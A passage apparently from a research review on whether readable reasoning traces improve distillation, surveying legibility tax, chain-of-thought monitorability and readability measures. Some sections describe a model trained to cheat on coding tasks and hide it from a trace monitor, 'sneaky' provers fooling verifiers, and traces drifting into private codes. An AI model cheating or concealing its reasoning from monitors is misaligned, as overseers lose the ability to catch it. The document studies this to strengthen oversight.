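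| Qwen, 32B | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Llama, 70B | 0.07 | 0.23 |

These are averages over the six languages. With English questions the score never rose above 0.02, but with French ones it rose sharply in all three students. The researchers suspect that the training data was mostly English and Chinese. If so, DeepSeek's filter removed mixed traces from the data but didn't teach the students to keep to one language when answering in other languages. A developer who wants readable traces for French or Arabic users probably needs training traces in those languages.

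### The legibility tax

The idea that readability reduces accuracy is older than R1. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, called this a "legibility tax", a term they took from a 2022 essay by the OpenAI researcher Jan Leike. They first trained a model on school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as training went on.

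Kirchner and colleagues then trained a large model, the prover, together with a much smaller one, the verifier. In each round, the verifier was trained to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover was then rewarded for getting the verifier to accept correct solutions in a "helpful" role and incorrect ones in a "sneaky" role. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and the helpful solutions became more accurate and easier for people to judge.

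By the end of training, people could judge the helpful solutions about as well as those the model had written before training, and the helpful solutions were correct much more often. They were still correct less often than solutions from the model trained for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the two accuracy rates as about 60% and 80%, respectively.

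Kim and Lee tried to avoid losing accuracy by training one model, the solver, for correctness and a second to translate its solutions into a form that a small verifier could check. On 1,024 test problems, the solver scored 57.0% and the translated solutions 56.9%, while a single model trained to do both jobs scored 22.3%. That last score may exaggerate the loss from making solutions checkable, because the single model had to write its solution without reasoning beforehand, which Kim and Lee name as another possible cause of its low score. They didn't test the translations on people.

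This result supports the proposal to write explanations separately more than it supports readable traces. A good translation helps someone check an answer. A monitor, however, needs to see what the solver wrote while working, and the translator may omit anything that doesn't help prove the answer.

### Better prose and truer reports

Many who value readable traces oppose training models to write them. The *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, recommends that, all else equal, companies not train traces to "look nice". OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) repeats the company's commitment not to directly optimize the traces of its frontier reasoning models.

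Korbak and colleagues worry that training a model to write more readable traces could make the traces less accurate accounts of its reasoning. A model rewarded only for its answers has no incentive to make its trace presentable, so the trace may contain things that the model would never put in an answer. Once the reward depends on the trace, the model can score higher by leaving those things out. They warn that rewards for brevity, valid-looking steps or a particular style could all have this effect. They make no recommendation on whether companies should show traces to users, because companies that did so might feel pressure to make the traces look safe. They also allow that supervising traces might improve a model's behaviour enough to justify some loss of accuracy.

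Distillation always puts direct pressure on the reasoning trace, because the fine-tuning loss scores every token in it. A student trained on R1's raw traces learns to imitate R1's candid tone, whether or not its own traces reflect how it reaches its answers. Training on tidy summaries adds another risk, because they omit the teacher's wrong turns and expressions of doubt, and the student may learn to omit its own.

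Readability still matters despite this objection, because nobody can use a trace they can't follow to check on the model, however complete it is. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore scores both legibility and coverage, which is whether the trace contains the reasoning that leads to the answer. It also raises the possibility that an AI monitor could understand traces that people can't, so legibility to humans may be essential only when humans do the reading.

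Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, score legibility and coverage from 0 to 4, then multiply the two scores and take the square root, so a trace that gets 0 on either gets 0 overall. They used an AI judge to score traces from gpt-oss-120B before and after training it with a penalty for length. On GPQA Diamond the combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.48, and it also fell on the two other tests. They trained one model to write less, whereas the students in *Compress-Distill* imitated shortened traces. Even so, the result suggests that compression can reduce legibility or coverage, which accuracy scores don't measure.

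They then tried to restore what was missing without rewarding style. The model wrote n traces t₁ to tₙ for a question q, each followed by an output o, and each trace received the reward

rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) × [log p(oᵢ | q, tᵢ) − log((1/n) Σₖ p(oᵢ | q, tₖ))]

Here |oᵢ| is the output's length in tokens. The reward is high when an output is much more likely after its own trace than after the average trace for that question. If a one-token output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.4 on average, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69. If every trace makes the output equally likely, the reward is zero, because the traces don't help predict the output. A model could get a high reward by using a private code, so a second term penalises changes in the outputs that follow a given trace.

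On GPQA Diamond, this training recovered 56% of the lost score and kept 80% of the tokens saved by compression. Anwar and colleagues also applied the method to a model they had trained to cheat on programming tasks and hide it. A monitor that read only the traces caught 1.4% of the cheating before the training and 37.4% after it. When they rewarded the model only for longer traces, the monitor caught 3.9%. The traces had lacked information about the output, and more text didn't supply it.

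## What in a raw trace helps the student

Raw traces are hard to follow, and they usually produce more accurate students than summaries or templates do. It doesn't follow that the difficulty itself helps. A raw trace also differs from its readable substitutes in length, content, wording and method, and any of these could account for the student's accuracy. Each explanation makes a different prediction:

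| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Room to compute: a model does a fixed amount of computation per token, so a longer trace allows more of it before the answer | Meaningless filler of the same length should also help |
| Content: raw traces include rejected options and checks | A tidy trace that keeps them should teach as well as a raw one |
| Familiar wording: the trace resembles what the student would write anyway | Traces that the student finds probable should teach best |
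| Search habits: the trace shows how to try something, check it and give it up | Such traces should help even if they end in a wrong answer |

If being hard to read helped by itself, students would do worse when trained on a clearer version of a trace with the same length, steps and habits. None of the experiments so far has compared two such versions.

### Length and readability change together

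In the four-way comparison by Bhambri and colleagues, the raw traces were the longest and the hardest to follow, and they gave the best accuracy in three of the four students. The templates were the shortest and, on most measures, the easiest to follow, and they gave the worst accuracy. In the Stine Bosse example, the raw trace has about 270 words and the template has 50. Word counts alone would therefore have predicted the same best and worst forms as the ratings alone.

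The post-hoc explanations do not clearly break this link, because they still read like thinking aloud, even though they are fairly long and raters found them clear. For a question about a bishop named Thomas Wenski, the explanation begins "Okay, the user wants me to explain my reasoning" and soon adds "Hmm, looking at the context again". The raw trace for the same question has "Wait a minute" at the point where the model finds the answer. The two forms share much of their style, so comparing them gives little evidence about clean prose.

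Length doesn't explain every score, however. Training on answers alone beat training on template traces in three students. After training on deliberately wrong templates instead of correct ones, Qwen3-1.7B wrote shorter traces, averaging 34 tokens against 46, and was 11 points more accurate. On the MARCO search questions, the same student wrote longer traces after the wrong templates, 85 tokens against 68, and was 6 points less accurate. A few more tokens therefore didn't reliably improve accuracy, but these traces are too short to show what happens between 50 and 270 words.

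### Filler and search habits

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, compared filler with search in Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They gave two 3-billion-parameter models the same reinforcement learning, after which Qwen2.5-3B reached about 60% accuracy and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%. Before this training, Qwen already checked its results and abandoned failing attempts far more often than Llama did.

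The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on Countdown traces and repeated the reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the traces to show chosen habits, such as backtracking or checking. As a control, they replaced the text with placeholder tokens, keeping the length the same. With placeholders, Llama still finished at 30% to 35%. With traces that included backtracking, it matched Qwen or did better. It did equally well when traces with the right habits reached wrong solutions.

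In Countdown, extra tokens did not help without the search, though the earlier New York University experiment with strings of dots suggests that filler may help in other tasks. Gandhi and colleagues measured accuracy only after reinforcement learning, which strengthened backtracking and checking, so a student that only imitates traces might gain less. Countdown also rewards trial and error more than most tasks do.

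Early in training, Qwen's traces included remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later, Qwen stopped commenting on failures and tried one combination after another until one worked. A reader would probably find the later traces harder to follow, though the search continued. A trace can therefore become less readable while keeping the part that helps the model, and the lost remarks weren't necessarily harmful.

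*NaturalThoughts* gives evidence from distillation without reinforcement learning. Its researchers chose sets of 10,000 R1 traces by different criteria and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set. An AI model labelled the strategies in every trace, such as self-checking and backtracking, and scored it for rambling from 0 to 10. The table shows the student's unweighted average score on four tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

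| How the researchers chose the traces | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| At random | 46.4 |
| Favouring long traces | 47.5 |
| Favouring varied strategies | 47.3 |
| Least rambling | 44.4 |
| Medium rambling | 46.4 |
| Most rambling | 45.9 |

The traces with varied strategies had almost the same spread of lengths as the random ones, so length doesn't explain their lead of about one point over the random set. This supports the idea that students learn from the range of methods in the traces. If rambling itself helped, the most rambling traces should have scored highest, but they didn't even beat the random set. The differences are small, though, and the sets contained different questions. The rambling scores were also close together, which makes them a weak measure.

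The least rambling traces did worst, and the researchers suggest that these traces contained too little useful reasoning. The content explanation would lead us to expect this, and it also fits the poor mathematics scores that Griot and colleagues found with cut-off traces. The CoTemp QA experiment could have tested it more directly, because the explanation for Stine Bosse keeps the seven rejected employers and the summary drops them. But accuracies for those two forms were not printed, so we can't tell how much the rejected options helped the student.

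### Putting the conclusion first

A rewriter can also keep a trace's content but change its order. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2025) presents PART, a method meant to let companies publish traces that inform users but make poor training data for competitors. PART removes self-talk such as "Hmm" and "Wait" and moves each intermediate conclusion ahead of the reasoning behind it. Using a program that looks for near-identical wording, the researchers found matches in the rewritten traces for 91% of the original passages, compared with 18% in summaries.

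Students learned much less from the rewritten traces. Across six comparisons with students of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, average accuracy in mathematics, coding and science fell by 6 to 12.5 points. The 14B student's average, for example, fell from 60.8% to 49.8%.

The new order is the more likely cause. A person can read a conclusion before its support, but a student that learns this order must write each conclusion before any of the steps that lead to it. This supports a narrower form of the room-to-compute explanation, in which tokens help only if they come before the result that depends on them. It is also consistent with the experiment on answer-conditioned traces, where most of the harm came from traces that gave the answer early.

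Ding and colleagues think the self-talk matters too, because of how fine-tuning works. The size of the correction that a token causes depends on how unlikely the student thought it was:

‖g‖² = Σᵢ pᵢ² + 1 − 2p_y

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the student's raw scores for the possible next tokens, pᵢ is the probability the student gives to token i, and p_y is the probability it gives to the teacher's token. If there are only two possible tokens, the expression equals 0.02 when the student gives the teacher's token a probability of 0.9, and 1.62 when it gives 0.1. Words like "Hmm" and "Wait" stayed improbable throughout training, so they had an outsized influence on it.

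However, a large correction isn't necessarily useful. The student may only have been learning when R1 tends to say "hmm". Ding and colleagues don't report separate results for removing the self-talk and reversing the order, so their experiment can't show whether removing self-talk alone would reduce accuracy. That result would help developers who want readable traces, since they would delete the self-talk but have no need to reverse the order. People who compared the rewritten traces with the originals mostly judged them equally informative, but nobody asked them which were easier to read.

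### A brief teacher and a long-winded one

*Compress-Distill* uses two teachers, which lets us compare traces that were short from the start with traces that another model shortened. Raw traces average about 3,800 characters for gpt-oss-120B and about 7,000 for Qwen3.5-397B, based on the figures for each dataset. The table shows the overall accuracy of students trained on each, and the share of test questions on which the student hit the output limit before finishing.

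| Student | Accuracy, Qwen traces (%) | Accuracy, gpt-oss traces (%) | Unfinished, Qwen traces (%) | Unfinished, gpt-oss traces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, LoRA | 52.8 | 56.9 | 8.6 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, full | 53.2 | 57.7 | 7.0 | 2.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 65.7 | 70.4 | 15.4 | 4.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, full | 71.5 | 75.4 | 6.1 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, LoRA | 86.2 | 86.6 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
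| Qwen3.5-9B, full | 86.6 | 86.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| gpt-oss-20B, full | 81.5 | 84.4 | 3.2 | 0.7 |

Students trained on the shorter traces did as well or better in all seven configurations, with half the training tokens. A longer raw trace is therefore not necessarily better training data.

Much of the lead probably comes from students finishing their answers within the output limit. Qwen3.5-9B nearly always finished after training on either teacher's traces, and gained almost nothing from the shorter ones. The Llama student trained with LoRA gained most, with its mathematics score rising from 45.8% to 69.0%. Medicine scores also rose in every configuration, by up to 4.4 points, but the output limit is less likely to explain those gains.

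By contrast, students lost between 2.2 and 5.1 points when Llama-70B shortened the Qwen traces. One possible reason is that gpt-oss wrote its brief traces while solving the problems, so they contain the steps it needed. A rewriter starts from a finished solution and can leave out a step that looks obvious afterwards but that a student would need to write down.

The amount of shortening could explain the contrast just as well. The gpt-oss traces are a little over half as long as Qwen's, whereas Llama-70B left about 14% of the Qwen text. Griot and colleagues did not test Qwen traces that a rewriter had merely halved. When they had Llama-70B shorten the gpt-oss traces to 21% of their length, students lost between 3.6 and 8.5 points. The loss was larger than with the Qwen traces in every configuration, even though the rewriter removed a smaller share of the text. This suggests that the gpt-oss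 traces had less text that could be cut without harm, although the raw gpt-oss traces also gave a higher baseline, because fewer students ran out of room after training on them.

Any advantage of the gpt-oss traces disappeared when Llama-70B compressed both teachers' traces. Students trained on the two compressed sets scored within about one point of each other in six of the seven configurations. The seventh involved the small student that often failed to stop.

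The teachers also differ in ways unrelated to length. They may favour different methods and make different mistakes along the way. Each collection keeps only the questions its teacher answered correctly, so the gpt-oss set has slightly more mathematics and slightly less medicine. The gpt-oss-20B student is from the same family as one teacher, which may have helped it, but the Qwen students did at least as well with the other family's traces. Nobody rated how readable either teacher's traces were.

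### Familiar wording

The idea that models learn best from familiar text is older than R1. *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (2024) reports that answers by GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 were much more predictable to Mistral-7B and Llama-2-13B than answers by people, and that both models learned more from them. The two sets of answers may also have differed in detail and consistency. Li and colleagues offered a similar explanation, based on familiarity, when their smallest student learned more from a 3B teacher than from a 72B one.

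A larger test came from Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* They had 11 reasoning models solve the same 5,000 mathematics problems, and trained five students on each model's traces. They then compared the students' accuracy with the traces' surprisal, which is the negative log-probability that appears in the fine-tuning loss. Low surprisal means that the student, before training, already found the text likely. These are the figures for six of the teachers, with Qwen2.5-7B as the student:

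| Teacher | Student's accuracy (%) | Average surprisal | Rank–surprisal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 52.0 | 0.65 | 2.89 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 50.0 | 0.77 | 2.95 |
| Nemotron-Super | 48.3 | 0.60 | 3.08 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 47.8 | 0.83 | 3.00 |
| Magistral-Small | 47.6 | 0.55 | 3.09 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 42.7 | 1.36 | 3.83 |

The least familiar traces gave the worst results, but the most familiar, from Magistral-Small, came only fifth. Yang and colleagues conclude that a trace should be new to the student but not too unfamiliar. To measure this, they divide the sum of the trace's token ranks by the sum of its surprisals, and a lower ratio is better. A token's rank is 1 if it is the student's most probable next token, 2 if it is the second most probable, and so on.

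If the token "Wait" is the student's second choice, with a probability of 0.1, its rank divided by its surprisal is 2 ÷ 2.3, or about 0.9. A token with a probability of 0.6 and a rank of 1 scores about 2.0, and one with a probability of 0.001 and a rank of 50 scores about 7.2. Lower is better, so the best scores go to tokens that have a low probability but still rank near the top of the student's predictions.

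For each student, the researchers ranked the teachers by this ratio and by the student's accuracy after training on their traces. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.86. Choosing traces by the ratio also worked better than existing selection methods for all five students, which is stronger evidence for the ratio than the correlation is.

Text that is familiar to a model may not be readable to a person. A trace that repeats the same check five times may tire a person, even though each repetition is easier for a model to predict. Familiarity also explains the CoTemp QA results poorly. Qwen3 models already write long traces, so if familiarity were the explanation, raw traces should have suited them better than they suited Llama models. But Llama-3.2-1B gained the most from raw traces, and Qwen3-8B was the only student that did better with another form.

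The experiment conflicts with *Compress-Distill* on gpt-oss. All five students scored about 7 to 13 points lower with gpt-oss-120B's traces than with R1's. They also scored 3.5 to 6.8 points lower than with traces from Qwen3-235B-Thinking, the closest match to the Qwen teacher in *Compress-Distill*.

Shmidman, Fredman and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason*, compared gpt-oss-120B and R1 on 242,000 mathematics problems that both had solved. R1's responses averaged 15,500 tokens and gpt-oss's 3,500. The two students were Nemotron-Nano-12B, which had previously been trained on R1's traces, and Mistral-Nemo-12B, which came out before reasoning models existed. The table shows the percentage of problems that each student solved at least once in eight attempts.

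| Test | Mistral, gpt-oss traces | Mistral, R1 traces | Nemotron, gpt-oss traces | Nemotron, R1 traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 30.0 | 23.3 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| GSM8K | 96.4 | 97.2 | 97.0 | 97.7 |
| MATH500 | 88.8 | 88.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 |

Students of the two teachers score about the same, and those trained on gpt-oss traces wrote only 16% to 44% as many tokens as those trained on R1's. But a problem counts as solved if any of eight attempts is right, which hides differences in reliability. A student with a 30% chance of success on each attempt has a 94% chance of solving the problem, and one with a 60% chance will almost always solve it. Mistral's lead on the AIME is two questions. After training on R1's traces, Mistral averaged 29,328 tokens per answer there, close to the limit of 32,768, so many of its attempts were probably cut off.

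The three studies may have reached different results because they used different amounts of training. Yang and colleagues used 5,000 problems, whereas the other two used more than 240,000, enough for a student to get used to an unfamiliar style. Nemotron's training loss supports this. It started low on R1's traces and barely moved, but on gpt-oss's traces it started much higher and fell gradually. The tests also differed, as Yang and colleagues relied heavily on competition problems and Griot and colleagues mostly on easier exam questions. Familiar wording therefore probably helps a developer with a few thousand traces but matters little to one with hundreds of thousands.

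Shmidman and colleagues also trained each student on the same number of tokens, about 11.5 billion. Judging by the average trace lengths, that meant about 14 passes through the short traces and about three through the long ones.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A better experiment would cross length with readability. CoTemp QA suits it well, because a program can compare the dates and write every version of a trace from the same facts. For Stine Bosse, the four versions might look like this:

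| | Readable | Hard to read |
|---|---|---|
| Long | Nine date checks in full sentences, each repeating the TDC dates | The same checks and repetitions, with vague pronouns and unexplained abbreviations |
| Short | The nine checks as a list, with the TDC dates given once | The same list in unexplained abbreviations |

All four versions contain the same facts, rule out the same seven employers and put each conclusion after its check. The long versions add repetition but no information. Researchers would need a group of readers to confirm that the versions differ in difficulty as intended. They would also need to measure the probability that the untrained student assigns to each version, since odd abbreviations make a text unfamiliar as well as hard to read.

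The number of training tokens is harder to hold fixed. If the long traces have 300 tokens and the short ones 100, three passes through the long set use as many tokens as nine passes through the short set. Training some short-trace students for three passes and others for nine would show whether the extra passes matter. The length limits would have to be high enough not to cut off any sequence or answer, and each condition would need several runs. The experiment should need only modest compute, since Bhambri and colleagues trained their students on a single GPU.

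If the hard-to-read versions produced better students at both lengths, the difficulty itself, or something that always comes with it, would be helping. If the long versions did better whether or not people could read them, room to compute would be the better explanation. If all four versions did equally well, the advantage of raw traces must come from something the design holds constant, most likely the rejected options and checks. A fifth version could test that by replacing the seven rejected employers with repeated text of the same length.

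The existing evidence points towards this last result. Placeholders didn't help in Countdown, the most rambling R1 traces weren't the best training data, and gpt-oss's shorter traces were competitive with longer ones in the two largest comparisons. Students did lose accuracy when rewriters removed steps or put conclusions first, but a readable trace can avoid both changes.

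## What readability scores measure

Testing whether hard-to-read traces help a student model requires a measure of readability. Bhambri and colleagues asked people to rate traces. Others have used an AI model as the judge or tested how well a weaker model can work from a trace. R1's traces came last in the human ratings, but they rank third among those of 12 models when weaker models have to use them. Calling raw traces the least interpretable kind therefore means little unless we know who is reading them and for what purpose.

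### Ratings without a test

Raters in the CoTemp QA study only scored their agreement with statements about a trace. Bhambri and colleagues planted no errors in the traces, so a rater who skimmed the text and one who checked every date could give the same scores. The instructions also described the reasoning as "a step-by-step explanation of how the model arrived at its answer", but neither the post-hoc explanations nor the templates record how a model reached its answer.

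The ratings for completeness are especially doubtful. Templates scored best on having no major gaps, yet the one about Stine Bosse never compares any dates. Perhaps a short text without hesitation feels complete. The scores are averages over five questions, so the Bosse template may have scored below the others, but all the templates follow the same form. The "faithfulness" score, which includes this item, reflects an impression of the text.

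The workload scores are also hard to interpret. At a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, the raw Bosse trace takes over a minute to read and the template about 12 seconds, so some of the extra effort must be reading time. The ratings are still good evidence of which text people would rather read, but they don't show which text would help people most if the answer were wrong.

### What people do with a trace

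In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people ten reasoning problems in the style of the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and an AI chatbot to help solve them. One group saw only the chatbot's answers. Another saw a summary of its reasoning with each answer. The third saw a full trace and then had to press a button to reveal the answer. The researchers picked problems so that the chatbot was right on exactly half of them, which meant a participant who always copied it would score 5 out of 10.

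| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Problems participants thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the chatbot (1–5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Workload (0–100) | 43.9 | 45.6 | 45.2 |

People who saw full traces did worst, beating simple copying by 0.46 problems, compared with 1.18 for people who saw only answers. Based on participants' own descriptions, 35% of the full-trace group used the chatbot as their main source of answers, and 21% worked out an answer before comparing it with the chatbot's. In the summary group, the shares were 28% and 29%. About a tenth of the full-trace group complained about the text. One called the responses "so incredibly long", and another asked the chatbot to "dumb it down".

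Length may not be the cause, because the groups differed in other ways. The other two groups used GPT-5, which doesn't reveal its raw traces, so the full traces came from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The two models were equally accurate on these problems, but they may write differently. Only the full-trace group had to press a button to see the answer, though Fernandes and colleagues think this should have encouraged people to reason for themselves.

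The comparison between summaries and answers alone is cleaner, because GPT-5 wrote both. The summaries raised trust but did not change performance. Since the chatbot was wrong on half the problems, the extra trust did not help the participants. Palod and colleagues also found that summaries made people more willing to accept wrong answers.

On the LSAT problems, workload scores didn't differ significantly between the groups, even though the full-trace group solved fewer problems. On CoTemp QA, people who read raw traces reported much more effort than people who read summaries. The LSAT problems are already hard, which may have hidden the extra effort of reading the trace, or participants may have skimmed it.

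Participants were also poor judges of their own performance. Within each group, the correlation between expected and actual scores was 0.10 or lower. Those who found the chatbot more interesting and exciting tended to overestimate their scores more. Judging your own score differs from judging whether you understood a trace, but both depend on feeling that you followed the argument, and an appealing text can give you that feeling even when you didn't understand it.

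Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, asked people to find errors in reasoning traces. They had GPT-5 solve arithmetic problems, logic puzzles and questions that require combining facts from several passages, and present its reasoning in six formats. They kept 27 problems on which all six formats reached the right answer. For nine of these problems, they planted one mistake, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, in each of 42 traces. Each of the 50 participants saw one problem in all six formats, some with a planted mistake and some without, and said which step was wrong, if any.

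The table leaves out the sixth format, a direct answer, because it has little reasoning in which to locate a mistake. A false alarm means the participant reported a mistake in a correct trace.

| Format | Preferred overall (%) | Ease of understanding (1–5) | Mistakes located (%) | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22 | 4.12 | 95.5 | 7.7 |
| Most common of several solutions | 0 | 3.61 | 73.2 | 12.5 |
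| A plan, then its steps | 26 | 3.62 | 57.1 | 19.2 |
| A series of smaller problems | 22 | 3.28 | 90.5 | 20.8 |
| A general template, then its application | 14 | 3.08 | 52.2 | 17.4 |

Participants liked the plan best but found only 57% of its mistakes. They rated the series of smaller problems harder to understand than the plan, yet found 90% of its mistakes. Plain steps ranked first for both ease and accuracy, but across the five formats, ease ratings did not reliably predict whether people would catch an error.

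The false-alarm figures deserve little weight because they differ by only three judgements. They match 2 false alarms in 26 judgements for plain steps and 5 in 24 for the smaller problems. The gap between plain steps and the plan in locating mistakes is much larger and less likely to be due to chance. Participants who saw one problem in six versions could spot a mistake by comparing them, though random ordering should have spread this advantage across the formats. Lim and colleagues also planted mistakes in the fact-combining questions for only two formats, the smaller problems and the template, so those formats had a different mix of tasks.

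All these traces were short, averaging fewer than four steps. They are closer to cleaned traces than to R1's long raw ones, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would find a mistake in a raw trace. It does raise doubts about rewrites that add structure for readers. Several rewriting methods tested on student models impose headings such as "Analysis" and "Reflection", and readers may like those headings without checking the reasoning any better.

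Participants also had trouble saying which steps mattered. Lim and colleagues asked them to pick the step that led most directly to the answer. Agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 across the formats, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Readers can apparently follow every sentence without knowing which ones the answer depends on.

### Scores from AI judges

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so many researchers have an AI model score the traces instead. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* does this even though its definition of legibility refers to human readers. Jose (2025) did the same in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, a study of 14 models. R1, R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed random words, nonsensical phrases and foreign characters into their traces, then wrote a coherent answer. The traces became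 less readable as the questions got harder. When Jose cut traces off where they became unreadable and made the models answer from what was left, accuracy fell by 53%.

If these results held for R1, they would be good evidence that a trace can help a model without making sense to people. But anyone can download R1, so many companies host it, and some may set it up badly. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist suspected that a faulty host had produced the gibberish. To check, nostalgebraist reran Jose's code on 100 graduate-level science questions, with three responses to each, and changed only the host, from Targon to Novita.

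GPT-4o, the judge in both runs, gives higher scores to less readable traces. The mean score fell from 4.30 in the first run to about 2.3 in the second, where no trace scored above 5. R1's share of incorrect answers also fell, from 40.3% to 28.8% overall and from 78% to 48% on the questions with the least readable original traces. The drop on those questions probably exaggerates the improvement, because choosing the questions with the worst original traces makes almost any second run look better. The overall drop doesn't depend on that choice, and a badly configured copy of R1 would explain both the gibberish and the extra mistakes.

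Jose replied under the post that the evidence was "pretty convincing" and that the paper doesn't properly support some of its claims. Jose regretted not checking each host's accuracy before using it, and added that the judge seemed to have inflated the scores of some traces that were legible but hard to follow.

This evidence therefore no longer supports the claim that R1 often writes gibberish. R1's traces are usually fluent, and the CoTemp QA raters probably had trouble with them because they were long and repetitive. Jose thinks the results for QwQ depend less on the host, but isn't confident of this. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* also describes difficulty reproducing unreadable reasoning in open models.

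The 53% drop is harder to interpret. It is consistent with unreadable passages helping the model, but cutting a trace short also removes any useful later steps. A better test would cut readable traces at the same points and compare the drops, or replace only the unreadable passages. Jose points out that unreadable reasoning could help a model and still be worse than readable reasoning would have been. In a separate check of 100 responses to each of 100 questions, Jose found very little overall correlation between readability and correct answers, although the correlation was positive for some questions and negative for others.

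Keeping only raw traces with correct answers wouldn't reliably remove a faulty host's gibberish from training data, because 18 of the 60 least readable responses in the original run were at least partly correct. Comparing the host's accuracy with R1's published scores before collecting the data would be an easy precaution.

The judge's comments also show that a single score can combine different problems. Three traces in the second run scored 5, the highest score there. GPT-4o's criticisms were complex chemical notation in one, a convoluted chemical name in another and repetitive explanations in the third. A chemist might have no trouble with the notation. A developer who filtered training data by such scores could discard traces with difficult chemistry along with nonsensical ones.

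AI judges also struggle to tell which steps matter. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured a step's importance by having the model continue from just before it and from just after it, 50 times each, and counting how often it reached its original answer. The importance of step a after the text s is the difference between the two rates:

importance(a) = P(same answer | s, a) − P(same answer | s)

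In a trace about a geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made "an error in the problem setup". This had no effect on its chance of reaching its final answer. It later wrote that the mistake might be in the coordinates of point A, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%, an importance of 0.42. The two remarks sound equally useful, but the second led the model to find a sign error.

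Du and colleagues asked AI judges to pick out the important steps from the text. Larger judges did better than guessing from how common such steps are, but all fell well short of the best score that sampling noise allowed. A judge fine-tuned for the task came close to that limit only on responses with wrong answers.

This also matters for rewriting. Griot and colleagues told their compressors to keep the "essential logical steps", which the compressors had to identify from the text alone. A rewriter may produce a smooth summary that omits the remark about point A because it looks like more hesitation. Du and colleagues measured what a step did for the model that wrote it. A student might need different steps, but there is little reason to think a rewriter would be better at identifying those.

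### Usefulness to a weaker model

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, avoid asking anyone for an opinion. They give a weak model part of a strong model's trace, let it continue, and check its answer. They call the result transfer utility. Suppose a weak model sees the first 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of a trace and answers wrong, right, right and right. The trace scores 0.75. If the weak model succeeds only after seeing the whole trace, the score is 0.25. In general,

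transfer utility = (1/|X|) Σₓ μ(x)

where X is the set of percentages tested and μ(x) is the weak models' accuracy after seeing the first x% of the traces. The researchers used steps of 2% and collected about 84,000 traces from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and LSAT problems. The two weak models were Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-1B. Neither had special training in writing long traces, and only traces that reached the right answer counted.

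Roytburg and colleagues use a second measure, based on entropy, for how evenly the help comes. The evenness score is 1 if a weak model first succeeds 25% of the way through one trace, 50% through the next, 75% through another and 100% through the last, and 0 if it first succeeds at the same point in all four. The table ranks the 12 models, with 1 as the best rank and the shortest traces ranked first for brevity.

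| Model | Its own accuracy (%) | Brevity | Transfer utility | Evenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70 | 10 | 1 | 8 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58 | 12 | 2 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70 | 11 | 3 | 10 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 81 | 4 | 11 | 5 |
| Magistral-Small | 62 | 2 | 12 | 3 |

The most accurate model, gpt-oss-120B, ranks second to last in transfer utility, perhaps because it skips steps that a weaker model needs. R1's long traces rank third, so text that people find tiring to read can still help a small model.

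The method favours long traces in two ways. Half of a long trace contains more text than half of a short one. Long traces also tend to include the answer early, followed by repeated checks, so a weak model can copy the answer instead of using the reasoning. In R1's trace about the round table, for instance, the correct answer, 720, appears near the start.

Roytburg and colleagues tested both possibilities. After they adjusted for length, the new ranking correlated with the original at 0.73. When they counted only the parts of each trace before the correct answer first appeared, the average correlation was 0.84. The ranking is fairly robust, though individual models could still move several places. Length alone doesn't determine the ranking either, since Gemma-3-12B writes the shortest traces, averaging 686 tokens, and still ranks above gpt-oss-120B.

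These results don't contradict the human ratings, because the comparisons differ. Bhambri and colleagues compared R1's traces with rewrites of those traces. Roytburg and colleagues compared R1 with other reasoning models. They didn't test summaries or human readers, and they acknowledge that people may need different things from a trace than weak models do.

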